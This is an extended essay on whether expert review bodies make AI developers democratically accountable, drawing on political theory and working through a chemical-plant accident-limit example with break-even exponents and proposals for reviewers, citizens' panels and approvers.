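Thousands of people may live near the chemical plant whose AI has to meet a limit on large accidents. To hold the developer to account themselves, they would have to find out which limit it chose, question it, and penalise it if its answers were poor. Few of them could do even one of these things. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein starts from this kind of inequality in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). Because weak people cannot punish strong organisations, she describes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party does so on their behalf.

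As Dania explains in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (2021), a surrogate can stand in at any of three stages: negotiating the standards, gathering information about whether the powerful party meets them, or imposing the penalty. In one of Rubenstein's examples, campaign groups penalise the World Bank for failing to protect or compensate Chinese peasants affected by its projects, but the peasants cannot penalise the campaign groups.

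METR is a surrogate at the information stage. When it found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not support its conclusion, it told the public something that hardly anyone outside the company could have worked out. But no surrogate acted at the penalty stage, so Anthropic faced no consequence beyond embarrassment.

Rubenstein would judge a surrogate by how closely its actions match what the people themselves would have done. METR's record on this is hard to assess without asking the public what it cares about. The public may well want to know whether companies could lose control of their AI, which is METR's main concern, but it may care just as much about hiring tools that reject people unfairly. Rubenstein considers surrogate accountability usually inferior to ordinary accountability, and Dania adds that surrogates often appoint themselves and may drift towards the concerns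 of an elite.

In a later article, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein argues that the real worry about organisations like Oxfam is that they might misuse their power, so *The Economist*'s question "Who elected Oxfam?" misses the point. Two campaign groups, one American and one British, led the support for a 2010 American law on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In her view, how they used their influence matters more than whether the Congolese had elected them. An expert body that reviews AI specifications has similar influence because it helps decide which risks get attention. It could misuse that influence even if every finding it published were accurate.

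### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a stronger claim for unelected bodies in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), arguing that they are part of democracy and do not merely make up for its absence. He thinks government should follow the reasons that people generally accept as relevant to public decisions. Elections encourage politicians to look for policies that those reasons support, but are less effective at keeping out policies that those reasons don't support, because a majority can favour itself and insiders can slip their own interests into a decision unnoticed. Citizens therefore also need to be able to challenge what government does, as newspaper editors can reject or amend what writers submit.

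Editors have some control even over articles they leave alone, because writers know the editors could step in. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has similarly influenced American laws, whose drafters often write with its estimates in mind.

Pettit would have a body independent of politicians make the decisions that politicians are strongly tempted to abuse. Many countries, for example, let a commission draw electoral district boundaries, because nobody should judge their own case. The Senate broke this principle in 2025 when it let the chairman steering the tax bill decide which budgetary objections to it were valid.

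The American limits on air pollution show how people can challenge an official decision. When the EPA rejected its scientific committee's advice on fine particles in 2006, states and organisations with lawyers went to court and got the decision sent back to the agency. A family living beside a busy road has the same right to clean air but much less chance of getting such a decision reconsidered.

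Pettit's argument does not show that experts should settle value choices. He accepts that people who agree on which reasons are relevant may still weigh them differently. They can then settle the matter by majority vote, by handing it to an impartial committee, or even by lot. People who want a slope of 1 for the plant's accident limit and people who want a slope of 2 both have reasons that anyone could accept as relevant. A vote in Parliament would be at least as good a way to choose between them as a panel of engineers.

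### Impartiality as a claim to speak for everyone

Pierre Rosanvallon, a French historian of democracy, thinks that an impartial body can have democratic legitimacy of its own. In his 2010 lecture *Democracy as Impartiality*, he points out that a majority is only part of the people, though elected governments act as if it were the whole. A body that favours nobody can also serve people outside the majority. He concedes that such a body does not represent citizens in the usual senses, because they did not choose its members and the members need not resemble them. But it can still pay attention to everyone affected, especially people who struggle to make themselves heard.

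Rosanvallon separates independence from impartiality. Rules can make an adviser independent, for example by preventing ministers from sacking her, but she may still be biased. Impartiality depends on how she behaves, so she has to keep demonstrating it. In *The Decentering of Democracies*, he describes legitimacy based on impartiality as never definitively acquired. The public can test it by checking whether an expert body follows open procedures, makes decisions that turn out well, and reviews its own work.

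Florida's hurricane commission does fairly well on procedure. Its members vote in public on each standard, and one seat belongs to the state's insurance consumer advocate. Rosanvallon describes a similar role in American regulatory agencies, where a public counsel presents the users' point of view at hearings. The UN's scientific panel on AI does worse. It publishes neither its members' declarations of interest nor a record of who disagreed about what, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is impartial.

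Citizens who lose faith in an expert body cannot replace it themselves. In France, the legislature had to abolish a broadcasting regulator in 1989, after three years of controversy and a scandal. Politicians can also abuse the power to remove experts, as the repeated dismissals of the EPA's air quality advisers suggest.

### Power without a mandate

An objector can accept that expert bodies are useful, fair and open, but still deny that they make anyone democratically accountable, because citizens did not authorise them and cannot remove them. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge because they know more, as Rost recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). For example, a doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but this does not entitle her to control your diet.

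Elections also allow voters to remove a government for any reason or none, whereas someone who appeals to a court or a scientific committee needs an argument that its members will recognise. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, describes political accountability to the people as arbitrary, and argues that legal and deliberative mechanisms cannot wholly replace it. A neighbour who simply does not want to live beside a plant that could kill a thousand people can vote on that basis, but she has no argument to submit to a technical review.

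Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of who may hold an organisation to account, which Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call delegation and participation. Under delegation, an organisation answers to those who gave it its power, and under participation, it answers to the people its decisions affect. World Bank officials can correctly say that they answer to the governments that created the bank, while campaigners can correctly call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect. In a national election the two ideas usually coincide, because voters both give the government its power and live under its laws.

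No expert body in the seven cases is directly accountable to the people its work affects. CBO answers to Congress, but its estimates affect people who rely on food assistance or pay tax. The public gave METR no power. METR depends on an invitation from the company, and the people whom the company's AI might harm have no say in the arrangement.

Delegation can make an adviser either an agent or a trustee, and the two roles lead to opposite views of the dismissals at EPA. If she is an agent who should do what her employer wants, an Administrator who replaces advisers he disagrees with is holding them to account. If she is a trustee, her duty is to use her own judgement to serve the purpose of the office. Grant and Keohane give the example of judges, whose duties include resisting those who appointed them when obeying would distort the law. An expert reviewer is useful only as a trustee, because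 an agent of the developer or the minister would withhold whatever that employer did not want the public to hear.

One difficulty with participation is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could sit in on the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. An official could list and invite the chemical plant's neighbours, but could not do the same for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, and no parliament represents all those users.

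Expert review can still be valuable to a democracy. Courts and auditors are not elected either, and *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an earlier paper by Keohane, lists eight accountability mechanisms that democratic societies use, some of which are not democratic in themselves. But a government cannot cite expert review as evidence that the public has had its say.

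### Lafont and blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection that better appointments would not resolve. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens must be able to see the laws they live under as ones they could endorse themselves. In her view, proposals to improve democracy by giving decisions to experts require citizens to obey without being convinced. Giving decisions to a randomly chosen panel has the same problem, because the panel bypasses everyone outside it.

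One of her reasons is practical. Experts who deliberate among themselves may reach better conclusions, but they don't change anyone else's mind, and the policy then depends on people who don't share the reasons for it. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book, describes this as a misalignment between the experts and those who must comply. The American limit on fine particles has met this kind of resistance. EPA's advisers agreed unanimously that the old limit was too high, but 25 states still went to court to overturn the new one. Persuasion might not have won them over either, because their resistance has more to do with cost than with misunderstanding the science.

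Critics replied that nobody can check everything, and that we all trust pilots, pharmacists and bridge inspectors. Lafont answers in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* by distinguishing political, reflective and informational senses of "blind deference". She mainly objects to the political kind, in which people have to accept decisions they have no control over. Taking a pharmacist's word about a dose is different, because the law on medicines stays open to public debate.

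This reply allows for a reviewer of AI specifications that informs decisions but does not make them. It applies much less well to the old NICE threshold. That figure determined which drugs patients in England could have, but few patients had heard of it and no minister had to defend it. The Citizens Council did not fix this, because 30 people discussing a question for a few days cannot change what the other 50 million think.

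Lafont does see a use for citizens' panels, as long as they start a public debate rather than replace it. A panel could, for example, draw attention to a question most people have not noticed. One such question is surely how strict a limit on AI accidents should be.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, is more willing to let citizens leave things to others. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, he presses Lafont on the division of labour in modern societies, where citizens are often ignorant of politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. His own work allows for this by asking citizens to choose the aims of their society and the trade-offs among them, and leaving the means to politicians, officials and experts. He says citizens remain in the "driver's seat" as long as everyone else faithfully pursues those aims.

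He relies on people with overlapping knowledge to verify this, rather than expecting ordinary citizens to do it directly. An economist understands some of what a climate scientist does, a legislator's adviser understands some of what the economist does, and the legislator understands the adviser. An expert intermediary for AI specifications would be one more link in such a chain.

The arrangement looks attractive for the chemical plant. Parliament would choose between slope 1 and slope 2, engineers would write the specification, and the verifier would check the system against it. Under Britain's new rules on medicines, ministers similarly set the threshold and NICE's committees calculate whether a drug meets it.

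However, aims and means are not fully separate. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, writing about climate policy, noticed that people revise their aims when they learn what the means involve. The NICE threshold also combines an estimate with a choice. Christiano can allow for both cases by letting citizens and experts talk more than once. Heather Douglas raises a problem that is harder to deal with, because it concerns the experts' factual work.

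### How much evidence is enough

Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived an older argument about what she calls inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Because scientists never have complete evidence, they have to decide when they have enough. A sensible decision depends on a value judgement about how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a reviewer must either certify the plant's world model or reject it. Let p be the probability that the model is seriously wrong, A the harm from certifying a wrong model, and B the harm from rejecting a sound one. Certifying does less expected harm when

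p × A < (1 − p) × B, or p < B / (A + B)

If a wrong certificate would be 9 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should certify whenever p, the chance of a serious error, is below 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as harmful, p has to be below 1 per cent. Two reviewers who agree that p is 5 per cent will give opposite verdicts if one uses the first ratio and the other uses the second, though neither has made a scientific mistake.

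In the review that ended in 2020, EPA's advisers split along these lines over whether the evidence justified a lower limit on fine particles. Part of the dispute was about statistics, but asking for more certainty before acting also means accepting more risk that people will die in the meantime.

The traditional defence of value-free science is that experts need not accept or reject anything, because they can report that p is 5 per cent and let politicians decide what to do. Douglas answers that experts already make the same kind of judgement in producing the 5 per cent. Her best-known example is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers over 12 years and counted different numbers of cancers. The pathologists had to decide how to classify each borderline slide, and one who was more worried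 about missing a cancer would classify more of them as cancerous.

An evaluator of AI makes such decisions constantly, including whether a chatbot's vague answer to a distressed teenager counts as a failure and whether a test that crashed halfway counts as a pass. The failure rate a minister receives depends on hundreds of these small choices.

This weakens Christiano's division of labour but does not defeat it. A legislature can give experts a simple rule for uncertain cases. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which in effect treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. An AI reviewer could instead be told to count borderline results as failures. Citizens could understand and debate such a rule, although they would never see the individual cases to which the reviewer applied it.

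### How outsiders can judge experts

If experts inevitably make some value judgements, citizens need a way to tell which experts deserve their trust. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2011 that laypeople can do this without understanding the science. They can check whether an expert has relevant training and a record of research in the field, and whether most experts agree. They can also look for signs of dishonesty, such as undisclosed payments or misleading quotations, and of irresponsibility, such as repeating a claim after other researchers have refuted it. Anderson used climate change as her example and thought that anyone with a high-school education and an internet connection could judge soundly.

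Her method suits climate science, which has thousands of researchers and a long public record. It works less well for evaluating AI companies, because the field is small, many of its members know one another, and the best evidence is often confidential. A layperson can learn that METR takes no money from Anthropic and that Accenture does, but not whether most experts would agree with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because most have not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

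The political theorist Alfred Moore puts less weight on the individual's verdict and more on whether anyone can object. In *Critical Elitism* (2017), he argues that people can accept an expert's authority without surrendering their judgement. They can reasonably refrain from questioning her as long as others are free to question her and sometimes do. On this view, public criticism is part of what makes expert authority acceptable. A good example is the unofficial panel of air pollution scientists who met after the EPA disbanded their panel. Most Americans never read the unofficial panel's report, but its existence gave journalists and judges a reason to examine the official advice more closely.

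Moore's argument holds only if critics can see the work. Florida lets them see the public part of a modelling firm's submission but not its code. If a reviewer published only a certificate, critics would have nothing to examine.

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens could also rely on the judgment of a panel of people like themselves. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen largely at random, to study its voting system for most of a year. They recommended a new one, and the province held a referendum on it in 2005. Many voters knew little about voting systems. Voters who had heard of the panel were more likely to support its proposal, apparently in part because they saw its members as ordinary people with nothing to gain. The proposal won almost 58 per cent of the vote and failed only because the government had required 60.

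MacKenzie and Warren consider this a reasonable use of trust. A voter who knows that 160 people without a stake in the matter studied it for months has better evidence than a party's advertisement. Lafont would worry that she is accepting their conclusion without knowing their reasons. But British Columbia's voters still made the decision and could have rejected the proposal. A panel that studied the plant's two accident limits and published its recommendation before a parliamentary vote would work the same way. It would need experts to explain the options, so the choice of those experts would matter as much as the choice of the panel.

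### Who checks the reviewer

A reviewer can be lazy, biased or wrong, so someone should review the reviewer, and someone else should review that person, and so on without end. Surrogate accountability makes this problem worse because the people it is meant to help have no power over the surrogate.

Extra layers of review help less when the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that each reviewer independently misses one in five of the faults in a specification. A second reviewer cuts the share that gets through from 20 per cent to 4, and a third cuts it to 0.8. But if 5 per cent of the faults lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, because they trained together and worry about the same things, and each still misses one in five of the rest, then 24 per cent get through with one reviewer, 8.8 with two and 5.8 with three. The share never falls below 5 per cent, however many more join.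 Adding one outsider who does not share the blind spot would catch more faults than adding a dozen insiders.

Rosanvallon accepts that endless review is impossible and settles for several tests combined with feedback from the effects of past decisions. The better-protected bodies in the seven cases already work roughly like this. CBO answers to a hostile Congress, outside economists rebuild some of its models, and its forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. None of these checks is the final authority, but one may catch a failure that another misses.

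For some questions, the chain of experts can end with a direct check. Any competent programmer can inspect the short program that checks a formal proof, and an engineer can measure a factory's chimney again. The choice of a slope can't be settled this way, so the chain has to end with someone who is entitled to choose and whom others can remove. In a democracy, that means a legislature and finally its voters. If the chain ends with another committee, someone would still have to give that committee the right to choose.

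### What the cases delivered

The table uses Bovens's three elements of accountability (information, debate and consequences) to show how far each kind of scrutiny went. It covers eight episodes from the seven cases and examines one value choice or disputed decision in each. The consequences listed are for whoever made the choice, not the reviewer.

| Reviewer and disputed choice | Information | Debate | Consequences |
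| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate panel: carbon removal in the scenarios | In the full reports | Nobody had to defend the discount rates | None |
| METR: Anthropic's risk reports | Conclusions, with much of the evidence redacted | In public, but Anthropic need not answer | Reputation only |
| CBO: the baseline for the 2025 tax bill | A second official estimate | On the Senate floor | The majority rejected the objection |
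| OBR: the 2022 mini-budget | No published forecast | After the event | The Chancellor lost his job, mainly because of the markets |
| Dutch planning bureau: party programmes | For parties that took part | In the election campaign | Votes, for many reasons at once |
| NICE: the higher threshold for medicines | No official estimate of the cost at first | Committee reports, but no vote | None so far |
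| EPA's air committee: the 2006 limit | Published advice | EPA had to give reasons in court | The court sent the limit back |
| Florida's commission: the RMS forecast | A public submission, with trade secrets withheld | Public meetings | RMS could not use the forecast to justify rates in Florida |

Scrutiny had the firmest consequences where a law required someone to respond to it, as at EPA and in Florida, but neither process involved voters directly. The Dutch costings reach voters when they can act on them, but an election settles so many questions that a party rarely knows which ones lost it votes. American voters likewise could judge the tax bill only along with everything else their representatives had done.

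Florida's commission is also an awkward fit because Grant and Keohane reserve the word accountability for mechanisms that expose and punish conduct after the fact. A body that must agree beforehand is part of a system of checks and balances. For a chemical plant, a check beforehand is plainly better than punishment after an explosion. But a developer that passes the check has not yet explained its choice of limit to anyone outside the commission, so a legislature that also wants accountability has to require it separately.

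On this evidence, expert scrutiny becomes part of democratic accountability when an elected body, or a court applying that body's laws, must respond to the findings. Where nobody must respond, as with the climate scenarios and METR's reports, the scrutiny only supplies information. That information can still be valuable, because a legislature cannot question a choice it does not know about.

### The same test applied to AI governance

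In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Bovens's conditions to six existing arrangements, five that govern AI and the nuclear inspection system that people often propose as a model for AI governance. He rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that use AI. The agency reviews the evidence before a device goes on sale, holds public advisory meetings, and can order a recall. Neither its staff nor METR's are elected, but Congress gave the agency's staff their powers and continues to supervise how they use them.

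Nuclear inspection also gets a strong rating, because inspectors can count centrifuges and test for traces of uranium. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it. Formal proofs attempt to fill this gap, but they succeed only to the extent that the specification and the world model are right.

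Rost rates the accountability of Britain's AI Security Institute as adequate, citing its published evaluations and the parliamentary committee that questions it. That seems higher than the institute's powers justify, since he also reports that it cannot require changes to a model or block its release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament if a company refuses access. The rating makes sense as a description of how the institute accounts for itself, but much less as a description of how well it holds AI companies to account, because one of Bovens's three elements is missing.

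Rost argued in April 2026 that the companies' voluntary commitments fail on all three elements, because companies define the risks, test themselves and interpret the results. Anthropic has since let METR work inside the company, and OpenAI has signed agreements with outside assessors, so the public now has more information. The other two elements have changed less. No forum can yet make either company justify the level of risk it accepts, although the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may give state authorities findings to act on. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's, and his six cases cannot show whether accountability is weak because the AI is so capable or because nobody has designed better institutions.

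Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people affected by an AI company's decisions need to be able to challenge them from outside, as well as be consulted. Companies such as Anthropic, which recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, have experimented with public consultation. But the company usually decides what is open for discussion, and research on commercial AI laboratories found that they mostly consult the public quickly and on narrow questions. Cohen and Suzor say that to challenge decisions from outside, people need the means to organise, a separation between those who make decisions and those who review them, and information that does not come from the company.

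An expert intermediary could supply the information and some of the separation, but it cannot organise the plant's neighbours. A residents' association would still be far better placed to demand a hearing with a readable account of the two accident limits than with a page of formulas.

Expert scrutiny depends on experts who can understand what they are reviewing. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume overseers understand roughly as much as those they oversee. Parliament can supervise a central bank because economists outside the bank understand what it does. If AI systems came to write specifications that no human expert could follow, expert reviewers would be as unable to assess them as members of parliament are now, and adding more human experts would not help.

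## How an outside body could review a formal AI specification

Suppose Parliament sets up a body to review AI specifications, and its first case is the chemical plant from the opening example. The developer has chosen a limit on large accidents with C = 10^-3 and an exponent of 1. Its verifier has proved that the AI will cause fewer than 10^-7 accidents a year that kill 1,000 or more people. All figures for the plant are illustrative.

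### Listing the choices

The reviewers first list every point in the specification and the world model where the developer could reasonably have chosen differently. They then separate what evidence can settle from what someone has to choose. Most points involve both.

| Item | What evidence can show | What somebody has to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant C | How often similar plants have fatal accidents | How often a fatal accident is tolerable |
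| Exponent a | What a stricter limit would cost | How much rarer larger accidents must be |
| Failure rate of a safety valve | What test and maintenance records say | How cautious to be where records are thin |
| People within reach of a gas cloud | Where people live and work | Whether to count employees, who are paid to accept some risk |
| Number of deaths | How many people die years later from exposure | Whether those deaths count towards N |

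The list should also say who made each choice. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that every specification in use needs an owner and a process for approving changes. In their example, the specification for an AI that suggests drug doses to doctors names the safety committee responsible for it and the two managers who must sign off each new version.

### Rechecking the result

The reviewers need the developer's working model, just as the academics who check drug companies' submissions to NICE need the companies' models. They also need a legal right to demand it. With the model, they can run the proof through their own proof checker. Public tools would make this easier. In its 2024 call, ARIA told the teams it funded to make their software open source, partly so that many parties could verify claims about AI systems.

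Checking the facts takes longer. Suppose the developer used the valve manufacturer's failure rate, but records from other plants show that the valves fail more often. When the reviewers put the higher rate into the model, the proof supports a weaker bound of 5 × 10^-7 a year, five times the earlier figure, and they keep both results.

### The break-even exponent

The reviewers could now announce that the plant passes with an exponent of 1 and fails with an exponent of 2. But they can say something more useful without choosing an exponent at all. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the plant meets the limit if

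10^-7 ≤ 10^-3 / 1,000^a

This requires 1,000^a to be no more than 10,000, so a can be at most 4/3. The plant passes for any exponent below 4/3 and fails for any exponent above it. People who want an exponent of 1 and people who want 2 can both accept this finding, because it doesn't say which of them is right. For a proved bound b, the break-even exponent is

a* = log(C / b) / log N

The finding can be restated as a question that most people can discuss, though few have an opinion about exponents. With an exponent of a, the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 10^a each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. That factor is 10 for an exponent of 1, about 22 for 4/3, and 100 for 2. An elected or deliberating body can therefore ask whether an accident that kills ten times as many people should have to be more than about 22 times rarer, in which case the plant fails.

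With the reviewers' valve data, the break-even exponent drops to 1.1, or about 13 times rarer. The plant passes on either set of data if members of parliament want the larger accident to be 10 times rarer, and fails on either if they want 100 times. They need to settle the dispute over the valve data only if their answer lies between 13 and 22.

The finding still depends on C. If C were 10^-2, as on the British line, the break-even exponent would rise to 5/3, or about 46 times rarer. The reviewers should therefore publish the formula so that anyone who prefers another C can redo the calculation. They also have to repeat it for accidents of other sizes, because the limit applies to every N. The plant passes only if the exponent is below the lowest break-even figure they find.

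### Getting an answer

The published report lists the choices, both break-even figures and any dissents. If two of the seven reviewers think even the higher valve failure rate is too optimistic, they add their own figure and explain it under their own names.

The report goes to a parliamentary committee, and the law requires the responsible minister to reply within a set period, such as 60 days. The minister could reply without answering the reviewers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a test for AI companies that explain who controls their systems. An answer must name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and describe a power to stop the system that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. They would publish anything less as a non-answer. By a similar test, a minister who writes that safety is the government's highest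 priority has not answered the reviewers. The minister could answer them by stating that the larger accident must be 30 times rarer, a standard the plant would fail.

Telling ministers the break-even figure is risky because it shows them which exponent would let the plant through. A government that wanted the plant could settle on 1.3, much as the Senate's budget chairman chose a baseline for his own party's tax bill. To prevent this, Parliament could fix one exponent for all such plants before the reviewers publish a result for any of them. To inform that choice, the reviewers could first show members several hypothetical plants and the cost of making each one meet a stricter limit.

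### Three possible mandates

A scorekeeper would publish conditional findings like the one about 4/3 and leave the decision to others. It would be the easiest body to set up and hard to accuse of imposing its own values. A developer could still influence its findings by withholding parts of the model, and politicians could by dictating its assumptions. Residents would gain a figure that their local newspaper could print and their representative could quote. If the minister ignored the finding, the plant would open anyway and the only penalty would be political.

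Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a small independent body that would judge the companies' answers by a fixed deadline, publish updates every six months and name the companies that had not really answered. They would close it if nobody used its work.

An approver could refuse the specification and keep the plant from starting until the developer changed it. This would protect residents more than a published figure would. However, an approver must use some exponent to reach a verdict. If Parliament has not set one, the experts make the value choice themselves. Developers would also have a strong reason to get allies appointed, and a minister who wanted a weaker approver could leave seats empty.

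A refusal would be legally binding, but the approver might be too timid to issue one. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years but still had not used its strongest power by the time the bank collapsed in 2023. They want a supervisor inside each leading AI company that could stop large training runs, the release of very capable models and the use of agents outside a test environment. The supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act, so that others could review them. A pooled fund would pay for the supervisors, and their powers over training and release would take effect only once enough companies had signed up, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, which gives them a stake in the idea.

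The remaining option is to pair the expert body with a randomly selected citizens' panel. The experts would calculate the break-even figure. The panel would hear from residents, the operator and engineers, and then say how much rarer the larger accident should be. A developer could not befriend the panel's members in advance because nobody would know who they were. Influencing the briefing would work better, since whoever writes it can emphasize the horror of a disaster or the jobs that a stricter limit would eliminate. The public would get a recommendation, with reasons, from people who have no stake in the plant.

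The panel's powers determine what happens if the government dislikes the recommendation. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade such powers from level 0, where the authority decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also controls how and when it makes decisions. At level 1 the panel only informs the authority, so the minister could ignore the recommendation. At level 2 the panel's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the decision is binding.

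Level 2 seems best for the plant. Parliament could overrule the panel, but only by a public vote. At level 3, a hundred unelected people would bind everyone else, and Lafont's objection to such shortcuts would apply fully. Parliament could also combine the mandates. A panel would recommend an exponent every few years, Parliament would confirm or change it, and an approver would apply it to each new plant.

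### The nearest proposals

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework applies to decisions about AI in general, including a company's rules for its models. They rate the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at level 4, because the rulings are binding and Meta doesn't decide each time whether to ask for one. They rate the board's policy advice at only level 1. Their checklist covers whether participants were well informed and whether watchdogs monitor how the authority carries out the decision.

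The framework does not explain how a watchdog would find a mistake in a formula. Suppose a panel wants the larger accident to be 30 times rarer, which requires an exponent of about 1.48. If a programmer enters 1.3 instead, the specification requires it to be only 20 times rarer. Few panel members would spot the difference, so the panel would need an expert reviewer after its decision as well as before it.

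*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose constitutions for AI models, the documents that set out the models' values and rules of behaviour. After three months of briefing, members would serve for two years and select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre, CAISI, would analyse the submissions and test models trained on them, but would not select the constitutions.

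This gives citizens leverage without a new licensing system, though a company could forgo the contracts. The council would choose between whole documents, so it could not take the accident limit from one and the privacy rules from another unless somebody had submitted that combination. A company could also pick the most lenient of the three, much as Florida's insurers can choose among accepted hurricane models. CAISI would have a lot of influence because it would probably help prepare the training material, and it could recall the council and suggest amendments. An administration that wanted a particular result could therefore work through CAISI without interfering with the random selection.

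Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to set and update the standards for AI audits in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They compare it to the boards that oversee accounting and aviation. Auditors would examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. The board could require every auditor to list value choices and report break-even figures. But since its job would be to set standards for auditors, somebody else would still have to review the plant's specification and decide how much risk is acceptable.

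Kumar and Jha's proposal comes closest technically to supporting this kind of review. They want specifications that specialists in a field can write themselves and a computer can enforce, with a record linking every blocked action to the version of the rule that blocked it. They are developing a prototype for AI agents that manage data warehouses, but had no test results when they published. In their scheme, the people who approve a specification belong to the organisation that uses it. In the drug-dosing example, the AI must withhold a recommendation if it finds any known contraindication. This rule trades some delays in treatment for fewer harmful doses, and patients have no part in choosing it. An outside reviewer could use the same records, but would need a legal right to see them.

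### Secrecy, staff and revisions

A world model of a chemical plant may include the exact sequence of valve failures that would release a toxic cloud, and publishing it would help a saboteur. The reviewers could examine such details in closed session, as Florida's commission does with trade secrets, and publish the value choices and the break-even figures. Anyone can calculate the bound that the developer proved from a break-even figure, but the plant's neighbours have a good claim to know that bound anyway. For the records that AI companies keep of their decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies give a reason and a time limit for anything they withhold, and never keep the existence of a record secret. The reviewers, not the developer, should apply these rules.

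Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends a single expert body with regulatory powers over the police's use of general-purpose AI, but acknowledges that concentrating scarce experts there could leave nobody else able to check their evaluations. Dividing up the work would help, because a chemical engineer can question the valve data without being able to read a formal proof, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the figure of 4/3. The rarest specialists would be needed only to check the translation between the engineering and the formulas. Fewer of them would be needed if more specifications were written in languages that engineers can use, as Kumar and Jha want.

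AI developers also change their systems often. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image features in less than a year, so an audit standard written at its release would soon have been useless. If the plant's developer revised its specification every four weeks and a full review took eight, the reviewers could check only every second revision.

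Reviewers could keep up with revisions by sorting them according to what they change. A change to C, the exponent or the definition of harm would need a full review. For a software fix that touched none of these, rerunning the proof might be enough. Reviewers would also have to state which version each finding covered, so that the developer could not use an old approval for a new system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have AI companies publish how long each new generation of a system took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. A growing gap would be a warning that questions about one version remained open while the company built the next, though it would not prove that a system was dangerous. They would also have each company state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. The plant's developer could make the same commitment.

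### Choices hidden in the world model

The reviewers' list may omit the most important choice because nobody recognised it as a choice. Suppose the plant's world model counts only residents, and no accident in it can kill many more than 1,000 people. Every August, a three-day music festival brings another 10,000 people to a nearby field, but the modellers left it out because it is so short.

Once the reviewers add the festival, the model includes accidents that could kill 10,000 people. If the verifier can prove only the old bound of 10^-7 a year for these accidents, the break-even exponent falls from 4/3 to 1. A plant that had some margin under the developer's own limit now has none. The field is empty for most of the year, so the developer could probably prove a better bound, but it would not have tried if nobody had asked.

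The neighbours probably know about the festival, which specialists in formal proof are unlikely to have heard of. The reviewers should therefore publish a plain description of whom and what the model includes, and ask local people what is missing before calculating anything. The reviewers can also remove one assumption at a time and see how much the break-even figure changes. This shows which listed assumptions deserve public debate, though it can't reveal one that everybody has overlooked.

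### Specifications in ordinary language

The specifications that leading AI companies now publish are written in ordinary English. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) called the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official rather than mathematical. The October 2026 version is also in ordinary English. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now rests on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address.

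Value choices are much easier to find in such a document because outsiders can read it without a confidential model or a translator. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published five days after the October version appeared, compares that version in detail with the previous one. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that users can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The change may make little practical difference, but a reviewer would want OpenAI to justify it. Mowshowitz also observes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases. A reviewer could send OpenAI hard cases and publish the company's answers.

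Checking whether a model follows the document is harder, because the document has no single reading to check against. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models against an earlier version of the Model Spec. They generated requests that put two values in conflict. One request, for example, asked for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Three AI models then judged whether each answer complied with the spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the spec's principles differently.

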